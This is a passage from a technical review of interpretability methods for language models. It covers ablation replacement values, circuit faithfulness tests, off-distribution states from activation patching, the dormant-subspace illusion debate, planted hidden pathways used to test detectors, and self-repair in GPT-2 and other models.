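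No formula gives $a^*$ for a real network. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the value by gradient descent, which may not reach the true optimum. The mean is the best constant if the loss is squared error and the rest of the network responds linearly to the component, as with the third toy unit, but most of a transformer is far from linear.

### Measurements on the IOI task

Li and Janson ablated the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI prompts.

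| Method | Average gap (KL divergence) | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, for the median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

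For the median component, then, spoofing by Li and Janson's definition makes up about 89% of the zero-ablation gap, 67% of the mean gap and 82% of the resample gap. The gaps are not all inflated by the same factor, so the methods also rank the importance of components differently. Zero ablation agrees only moderately with counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson consider perhaps the best of the earlier methods where a good matched prompt exists. Optimal ablation agrees most closely with counterfactual ablation and needs no matched prompts.

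Counterfactual and optimal ablation also give gaps of similar size for the median component, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap. Most of that difference must come from components with unusually large counterfactual gaps.

Gaussian noise causes a different problem. Researchers use it in causal tracing, a method for finding where a model recalls a fact. They add noise to the words for the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restore one group of components at a time and measure how much of the probability of the right answer ("Paris") returns. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the right answer had an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise lowered this to 12.3%, while replacing the subject with an optimal constant instead lowered it to 8.7%.

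Recall also appeared more concentrated in particular layers with the constant than with noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, whereas no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Around layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The differences between layers may be less distinct with noise because it leaves some information about the subject in place. Nobody knows where these facts are actually located, so the more concentrated result is not necessarily more accurate.

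### What optimal ablation does not fix

Some components have no neutral value. For example, if later layers depend only on whether a unit's output is above zero, any constant that replaces the output will act as a definite yes or no, and this will be the wrong signal for some inputs. Li and Janson accept that some spoofing will remain in cases like this, where a component normally carries strong and exact information.

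An optimised constant may also activate a mechanism that the intact model does not rely on for the task. Li and Janson think this unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many spare mechanisms would waste a model's capacity. The IOI task fits this argument poorly, because GPT-2 small has backup name mover heads. Such backups can hide a component's importance whatever replacement value is used.

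The constant is also fitted to one task, so like a mean, it can supply whatever a component contributes equally on all of that task's prompts, such as a general push towards predicting names in IOI.

These limits affect how to interpret the circuit results of Li and Janson, who searched for IOI circuits of various sizes under each ablation method. At 1,000 connections, the best circuits under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Some of that advantage arises because the search trains optimal ablation's constants to reduce the loss on the same task.

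Li and Janson's comparison with hand-built circuits is more persuasive. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-built IOI circuit had a gap only 29% smaller than that circuit's. Under the other methods, the search found smaller circuits with gaps 84–85% smaller. The hand-built circuit came from a detailed study of the model, so Li and Janson suspect that the other methods made it look worse than it is. This is reasonable, although it assumes that the hand-built circuit is roughly right.

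### Zero and mean in different networks

Morcos and colleagues compared zero and the mean as replacement values in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They ablated feature maps cumulatively, calculating a separate mean for each position in the map. Replacing activations with zero did significantly less damage than replacing them with the mean. They had warned that performance would probably suffer drastically if the replacement was a value the unit hardly ever takes.

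That warning suggests an explanation, though they did not test it. Their networks used the ReLU function, so zero is an ordinary output for many units. A unit that outputs 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest has a mean of 1, which it never outputs. Mean ablation of many units at once would leave all of them slightly active on every image.

García-Carrasco and colleagues found the opposite in GPT-2 small. They worked backwards from the last layer, ablating one component at a time and permanently removing it if the KL divergence rose by less than a threshold. One of their tasks was to predict the third letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CE". With mean ablation, the model still got every test prompt right after they removed all but two attention heads, provided they kept the MLP blocks. With zero ablation, accuracy collapsed once the model shrank by more than about 20%.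 They suggest that zero ablation is more likely than mean ablation to push later components outside their normal range.

Neither value is therefore safe for all networks. Zero can be safe for a network trained with dropout, a common technique that sets random units to zero at each training step. Li and Janson point out that such a network learns to treat a zero as missing information. But retraining with dropout produces a different network from the one the experimenter wanted to study. It also tends to spread each computation over many components, which makes it harder to locate.

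### Effects on circuit faithfulness

A faithfulness test puts replacement values into most of the network at once. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. Their retests of the IOI circuit show the effect of each choice:

| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
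| Use values from matched prompts instead of means | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every token position, not just those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Calculate the means from more prompts | Higher |

(Miller and colleagues call the matched-prompt version "resample ablation", but in the terms used above it is counterfactual.)

The score also depended on the order of averaging. The original test averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then calculated the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. The first method gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. The second gives the average of 75% and 500%, which is about 288%. On some real prompts the percentage was in the tens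 of thousands. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but often not on individual prompts, and a single score doesn't show this.

Some of these discrepancies are avoidable. The IOI circuit is a claim about particular connections at particular token positions, so the test should ablate connections at those positions, as Miller and colleagues recommend, rather than whole heads, as the original test did. The recommended test gave a median score well over 100%. But Miller and colleagues think there is often no correct answer for the other choices, including the replacement value.

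They demonstrated this with a tiny transformer whose workings are known exactly because it was compiled from a program instead of trained. At each position in a string of letters, it outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections runs from the input to an attention head, which uses only the position of each letter from it. Because positions are the same for every string, replacing the connection's values with those from another string preserves the needed information, and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection seems essential, as happened with the first toy unit.

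An earlier study tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this model. All three used or approximated resampling, but the study scored them against the circuit needed under zero ablation, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and scored all three against the circuit needed under resampling, all three got perfect scores.

### When the choice matters

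Some conclusions hold whatever the replacement value. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested five language models on six tasks and found that ablating one task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks harmed other tasks about as much as its own. They used zero ablation, although they regard zero as an arbitrary value for a component, and their conclusions stayed the same when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation. For these circuits, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 across 180 combinations of model, circuit and task. For circuits made of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they chose the neurons.

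*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reported task-specific damage from counterfactual ablation, and similar results from mean and zero ablation.

These findings are compatible with the large disagreements on IOI. Both 2026 studies ablated whole groups of components and compared the harm to one task with the harm to another. If a replacement value adds a similar amount of spoofing to both measurements, much of it cancels out in the comparison. Removing an important group may also damage performance so badly that the replacement value makes little difference. Li and Janson, in contrast, measured single components, most of which have small effects that spoofing can easily outweigh.

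The choice of replacement matters most when a claim depends on the exact size of an effect, the ranking of individual components, or whether a borderline component belongs in a circuit. García-Carrasco and colleagues made a smaller version of GPT-2 that answered every IOI test prompt correctly, though it contained only 57% of the heads in the hand-built circuit. One reason they suggest is that a head can matter under one kind of ablation and still be replaceable by its mean.

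Running more than one method can also help explain a result. If a component matters under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, it probably supplies a constant value, like the unit that always outputs 5. If it matters under mean ablation but not under resampling, the later layers are probably reacting to an average that the component never outputs.

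## Interventions that create unnatural internal states

A replacement value can be ordinary and still put a network into a state that no natural input produces, which researchers call an off-distribution state. Heights of two metres and weights of 45 kilograms both occur, but hardly ever in the same person. Patching, in which an experimenter copies part of a network's state from another input and leaves the rest alone, may create a combination that is just as odd. The later layers had no training on such a state, and they may produce the expected answer through a computation that the network never otherwise uses. Most of the evidence on this comes from patching, because the experimenter predicts a particular answer and the network can give it for a different reason than the one proposed.

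### Mixing two natural states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a short proof that swapping coordinates can produce such states. Suppose that a network's state has two coordinates, and that the natural states for one class fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Take two natural states, $c + u$ and $c + v$, where neither $u$ nor $v$ is longer than $r$. The patched state $\hat{h}$ has the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other:

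$$\hat{h} = c + (u_1, v_2), \qquad \|\hat{h} - c\|^2 = u_1^2 + v_2^2$$

The patched state, $c + (u_1, v_2)$, lies outside the disc whenever $u_1^2 + v_2^2 > r^2$. The worst case combines the rightmost point of the disc, $u = (r, 0)$, with the topmost point, $v = (0, r)$. The patched state is then $c + (r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, or about 41% farther out than the edge.

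That point is a corner of the square that encloses the disc. In general, swaps can never leave a region that contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. A convex region with this property must be a box with sides parallel to the axes, and there is no particular reason to expect a network's states to fill a box. Still, the proof shows only that some swaps leave the region; typical swaps may not.

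Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move the internal states of language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from natural ones. Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two classes of input to the current state. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions that carry a chosen variable. They compared altered and natural states by the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. With all three methods, the altered states were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other. Grant and colleagues point out that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

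Interventions can move a model's internal state very far from its natural states. In activation steering, an experimenter adds a fixed vector to the model's state to change its output in a chosen way. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) examined one task in a Qwen model and one in a Llama model. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change between the task's two kinds of input. Vectors of natural length had almost no effect.

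### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An unnatural state matters only if later layers respond to what is unnatural about it. Grant and colleagues call a divergence from natural states harmless if it lies in directions that do not affect later computation. For example, if the next weight matrix $W$ maps a change $v$ to zero, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so adding $v$ to the state $h$ does not affect later layers. An unusually large positive value is also harmless if later layers depend only on whether the value is positive.

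A "pernicious" divergence activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. Grant and colleagues show this with a tiny network whose state has four numbers, $h_1$ to $h_4$. Three units read the state, and each outputs zero if its total is negative:

- Unit 1 computes $0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5$.
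- Unit 2 computes $h_2 - 0.5$.
- Unit 3 computes $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$.

The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the three outputs is positive. The average difference between the A states and the B states is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to a B state should turn that state into an A state.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
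| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after patching: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after patching: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches work, but the patch on (0, 0, 1, 0) works entirely through unit 3, which no natural input activates. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would judge the two patches equally successful.

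Grant and colleagues add that moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states silences unit 3 and undoes the change of class. They take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the effect. The check is weaker than it looks for this network, because the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, and the network does not assign that average to class A either.

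A patch can also look safe in one context and change the behaviour in another. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a number that depends on the context. After the patch, the network chose class C once this number passed 0.75, although no value below 1 would make it do so on natural inputs. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would have missed this change, and nobody can test every context.

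Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. If a direction changes the output through a hidden pathway, the experiment still shows that the direction can control the output, but not that the network itself uses it.

### The dormant-subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already found such a pathway when patching along single directions. For a direction $v$ of length 1, this kind of patch changes the state $h$ to match the other input's state $h'$ along $v$ and nowhere else:

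$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Their toy network turns an input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$. Its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals $x$. The first number is disconnected because it never affects the output. The second is dormant because it is zero on every input, but changing it would change the output. The third carries the value of $x$ to the output.

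Suppose the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5, whose hidden state is (5, 0, 5).

| Direction patched | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mixture of first and second, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along the mixture works as well as patching the true signal, even though patching either number alone has no effect. This happens because the disconnected number differs between the two inputs, and patching along the mixture transfers part of that difference to the dormant number.

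Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They studied the layer 8 MLP block, which is between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction that carries the order of the two names, then patched it between prompts that differed only in that order. They measured how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average, and a negative value means the patch increased the logit difference.

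| What they patched | MLP block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the direction has no effect on where the name movers attend.)

In the MLP block, most of the effect came from the disconnected part, and patching the whole block slightly helped the model. In the residual stream, the three figures are similar, and Makelov and colleagues regard the direction there as genuine. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP block's weights with random ones, so a direction can be effective without reflecting anything the block has learned. They expect similar directions to exist in most MLP blocks between two communicating components.

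### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that such directions are common in MLP blocks but call them simple facts about the geometry of representations. Natural states vary along disconnected directions too, so a genuine representation will usually have a disconnected part. A test that removes this part may therefore reject good explanations.

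Their example is the third number in the toy network, which everyone agrees is genuine. The output depends only on changes along (0, 2, 1). Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector preserves only 20% of the effect, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

This counterexample depends on whether the remaining vector is rescaled to length 1 before patching, as Makelov and colleagues do. Wu and colleagues say rescaling would make the loss larger, but it restores the full output of 5. The illusory mixture also gives 5 after rescaling, because the toy network has one output and both vectors reduce to the same direction. Without rescaling, the mixture keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine direction. The test cannot distinguish genuine directions from illusory ones in this network, so the toy example does not settle the dispute.

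Wu and colleagues also criticised the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer to the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. When they repeated the search, patching changed the answer in about 4% of cases in the MLP block and 70% in the residual stream. They add that the logit difference can fall by half without changing any answer, as when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to the same task and that three components with effects this large would together change the answer.

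Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may only have learned to return the other prompt's answer. The objection does not apply to the IOI direction, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates.

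Makelov and colleagues concede that their results could also be explained if the MLP block contained two real signals that normally cancel, and patching one direction separated them. They think this unlikely, because it would have to be true of almost every MLP block between two communicating components. Much of the dispute is about what a patch is meant to show. This one shows that changing the direction shifts the model towards the wrong name, but not that GPT-2 normally uses the block to pass on the order of the names. The −8% from patching the whole block is good evidence that it does not.

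### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turned this comparison with the whole state into a general check. They split a state into parts at right angles to each other and proved that, to first order (treating the output as if it responded linearly), the parts' separate effects sum to the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. By this arithmetic, everything in GPT-2's layer 8 MLP block apart from the DAS direction would contribute about −8 − 46.7, or −55%.

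Patching a direction found by DAS often changes a model's answer more than replacing the entire input does. On a sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a single direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the usual training loss, which rewards larger effects without limit. When they changed only the loss, to target the effect of replacing the whole input, DAS came close to that effect across fourteen models. A larger effect is therefore not by itself better evidence that a direction carries the variable.

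### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful patches worked for the right reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" in one task, and "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that" in the other.

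A planted unit measures the model's state $x$ along some direction $u$ and activates only above a threshold $b$:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b)$$

Liu and Chen set $b$ slightly higher than the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any of their prompts. The unit therefore never activates on those prompts, and the model's behaviour stays the same. A patch that pushes the state further along $u$ can activate it. They planted 24 units at a time and varied where the units sent their output:

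- Silent pathways write directly to the residual stream.
- Hijack pathways drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways drive 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways drive 128 neurons but keep each one within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. After each successful intervention, they switched off the planted pathways. If the answer changed back, the patch had worked through the wrong mechanism.

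They then checked whether researchers could have detected these cases without knowing about the pathways. An obvious method is to measure how far the patched state lies from natural states. Liu and Chen's own method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at later layers instead:

1. For each later MLP neuron, record its range on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
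2. Apply the patch again, but force every later neuron to stay within its range.
3. Measure how much of the logit difference (LD) disappears, relative to a typical natural one.

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD} - \text{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |\text{LD}|}$$

A value near zero means the answer did not depend on unusual neuron activity. A variant of HPC first moves each layer's activity to a flat surface fitted through the 30 most similar natural examples. This step can also remove unnatural combinations.

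The table gives the range of average scores across models and tasks. Each score is the probability that a method rates a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Silent, hijack and distributed pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
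| HPC with the fitted surface | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural states was often worse than chance at identifying patches that succeeded through a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, in every model, these patches were closer to natural states than patches that succeeded through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small shift can activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

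The high HPC scores are less impressive than they look, as Liu and Chen acknowledge. A silent unit's natural range is exactly zero, so forcing it into that range switches it off, which is almost how they defined a wrong-mechanism success. On the in-range pathways, which are the harder test, plain HPC scored 0.70 or less except on the verb task in GPT-2. The fitted surface raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B, but the pronoun task scores were still only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B.

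Liu and Chen also confirmed that training a direction makes the problem worse. When they trained DAS on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS training favors whichever route most easily produces the answer, and a high success rate does not show whether that route was planted.

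### Hidden pathways in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a test can detect but not how often such pathways occur naturally, so Liu and Chen also applied HPC to the unmodified models. They added the IOI task for every model except Pythia-1.4B. They counted a success as suspicious if forcing neurons into their natural ranges removed more than a typical natural logit difference. With ordinary patching, mean-difference patching and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model or task.

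They also ran a version of DAS that could not use the direction DAS had originally found or the directions along which natural states vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one of those high-variation directions excluded, none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious, probably because the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions. A success after excluding them is therefore not necessarily an illusion.

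In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 restricted successes on the verb task were suspicious with one high-variation direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded. On the pronoun task, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All these cases came from patches at the last token, where patching the whole state produced none. The share of about 30% on the verb task is large, but restricted DAS succeeded on only 6% of the examples there. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because later layers' reactions to the forced values may exaggerate the dependence.

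The low figures elsewhere are only partly reassuring. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes through silent, hijack and distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. HPC also covers only MLP neurons at the last token. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that when DAS directions inside a network had more effect than the whole state, the excess came mostly through attention, where HPC would not detect it directly. Liu and Chen's results still suggest that ordinary patching on these tasks seldom depends on individual neurons leaving their natural ranges.

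### Keeping altered states natural

Grant and colleagues added a term to the DAS training loss to keep patched states near natural ones. For each patched state, they averaged natural states that had the variable values it was supposed to combine, and penalised its distance from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the success rate. In an artificial task with ten classes, training with this term alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and both versions succeeded more than 99% of the time. The resulting directions also worked better on classes they had not been trained on.

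Better transfer is a benefit, but Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways. Liu and Chen's results make this a serious limitation, since the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were often the closest to natural states. The average itself may also be unnatural, like the average of the two A states in the tiny network.

Other researchers use a more detailed model of natural states. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on one billion residual stream activations. They repair a steered state by adding noise and using the diffusion model to remove it, which moves the state back towards natural ones. This made steered models write more fluently at the same steering strength. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation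 and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface through the natural states for concepts such as the days of the week. Moving a state along this surface gave more natural outputs than moving it in a straight line. Both methods are useful for controlling a model, but as evidence about mechanisms they have the same weakness as the distance measures, because they correct the state where the experimenter changes it and do not show which route the later layers then use.

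Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in the later layers while training DAS, though they tested this only on GPT-2. On the pronoun task with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, the share of successes that came mainly through the planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS had mostly switched to the model's own mechanism. The penalty did not help when DAS could not use the genuine directions. DAS then succeeded less often, but 92–100% of its remaining successes still came through the planted pathways.

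## Backup components and self-repair

An ablation can understate a component's importance because later components compensate for its removal. If a head raises the right answer's logit by 2, and later heads add an extra 1.8 when it is removed, the logit falls by only 0.2. Researchers call this self-repair. The 0.2 drop correctly measures the effect of removing the head, but it is a poor estimate of the head's contribution in the intact network.

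### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in GPT-2 small while checking their work on the IOI task. Most kinds of head in their circuit came in several copies, so they ablated all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any others. To their surprise, the logit difference hardly fell. They then repeated their original search on the ablated model, took the eight heads with the largest direct influence on the logit difference, and called them backup name movers.

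When the name movers are intact, four of these eight heads closely resemble them, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subject of the latest clause. The label "backup" therefore describes what the heads do after the ablation, and several of them may normally do something else.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference before and after zeroing the name movers.

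| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The backup heads made up 1.11 of the lost 2.52, and the other heads made up 1.16, so the backups supplied only about half of the compensation. The other heads include the two negative name movers, so some of the recovery may come from heads that stopped opposing the answer rather than from heads that took over the name movers' role.

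### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They gave their 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and studied the logit of the model's top answer. To explain why ablating a layer usually lowered this logit by less than the layer's direct effect (DE), the amount its own output adds, they ablated one layer $m$ at a time, using its output on other prompts, and added up the changes in the later layers' direct effects:

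$$\text{compensation}_m = \sum_{l > m} \big(\text{DE}_l^{\text{ after ablating } m} - \text{DE}_l^{\text{ intact}}\big)$$

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The late MLP blocks normally lower the top answer's logit, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

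Backup and erasure imply different things about the ablated component. Suppose that a component adds 2 to a logit. If a backup adds 2 whenever the component is missing, the total is 2 with or without the component. If a later component subtracts whatever the first one added, the total is always 0. Ablating the first component changes nothing in either case, so the ablation cannot distinguish an important component with a perfect backup from one whose contribution is always cancelled.

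Compensation by later attention layers and reduced erasure together restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where both responses were strongest. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between an attention layer's direct effect and the later compensation explained 92% of the variance. Later attention layers did more of the compensation after early ablations, but at layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from reduced erasure.

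### Self-repair of single heads

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

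where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct next token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair when they ablated many of the later attention heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. In Pythia-1B, the repair was usually incomplete when averaged over a million tokens. It also varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect on a token barely predicted the effect of ablation. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation or follow a simple rule.

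They also argue that incomplete repair is only a moderate problem for finding circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, and these still stand out after losing part of their measured effect, though borderline components are easier to misjudge. This is reassuring for ordinary text, but less so for a narrow task like IOI, where the repair is nearly complete.

Self-repair also occurs outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports it in networks that make predictions from tables of data, after layers were skipped, repeated or swapped. One of these networks, TabPFN 2.5, typically did not recover from damage to its early layers.

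### LayerNorm rescaling

Rushing and Nanda found some repair even for heads with no attention or MLP layer after them. The cause was LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$, proportional to the length of the stream's vector, before the model computes its logits. If an ablation shortens this vector, $S$ falls to $S'$, and whatever remains in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

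Let $r$ be the final residual stream, $\Delta h$ the change in the head's output, and $w$ the direction that the unembedding step reads for the correct token. The logit is $r \cdot w / S$ before the ablation and $(r + \Delta h) \cdot w / S'$ after it. Subtracting the first from the second gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

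Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the ablation makes $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. Self-repair is therefore 0.19, or 38% of the head's contribution, although no other component has changed its output.

Ablation tends to shorten the residual stream because the output of a head that strongly predicts the right token usually points in a similar direction to the outputs of other components. Rushing and Nanda tested this on one head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. $S$ fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99% when they replaced it with the mean, and 100% when they replaced it with zero. For another head in the last attention layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though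 the head's direct effect had also been to raise it.

Across many layers and models, LayerNorm made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect was largest. This figure is only a rough guide because Rushing and Nanda capped each token's share between 0% and 100% before averaging. Some shares were so extreme that the averages were too erratic to interpret without the cap.

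LayerNorm also contributes much less to self-repair under some interventions. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined on a true-or-false task. They swapped a neuron's activation between matched true and false statements, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream vector as deleting an output does. Experimenters can also remove LayerNorm's contribution by holding $S$ at its normal value during the ablation.

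Some of the remaining repair comes from individual neurons that erase less of a head's output when the head is ablated. The final MLP block of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but in over 40% of cases the neuron that repaired most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons involved change with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

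### Why self-repair occurs without dropout

Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout had made GPT-2 robust to missing components. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because the model that McGrath and colleagues studied also repaired itself and was trained without dropout. Self-repair seems to waste parameters in such a model, since its components are never ablated in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates might occasionally break a component, which would favor robustness in the same way as dropout. Nobody has shown that such breakages happen often enough to have this effect.

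Rushing and Nanda favour another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, which each layer tends to improve. Several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that stops later heads from repeating it. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal never appears and a later head does the job instead, so the model can compensate without a mechanism specifically for repair.

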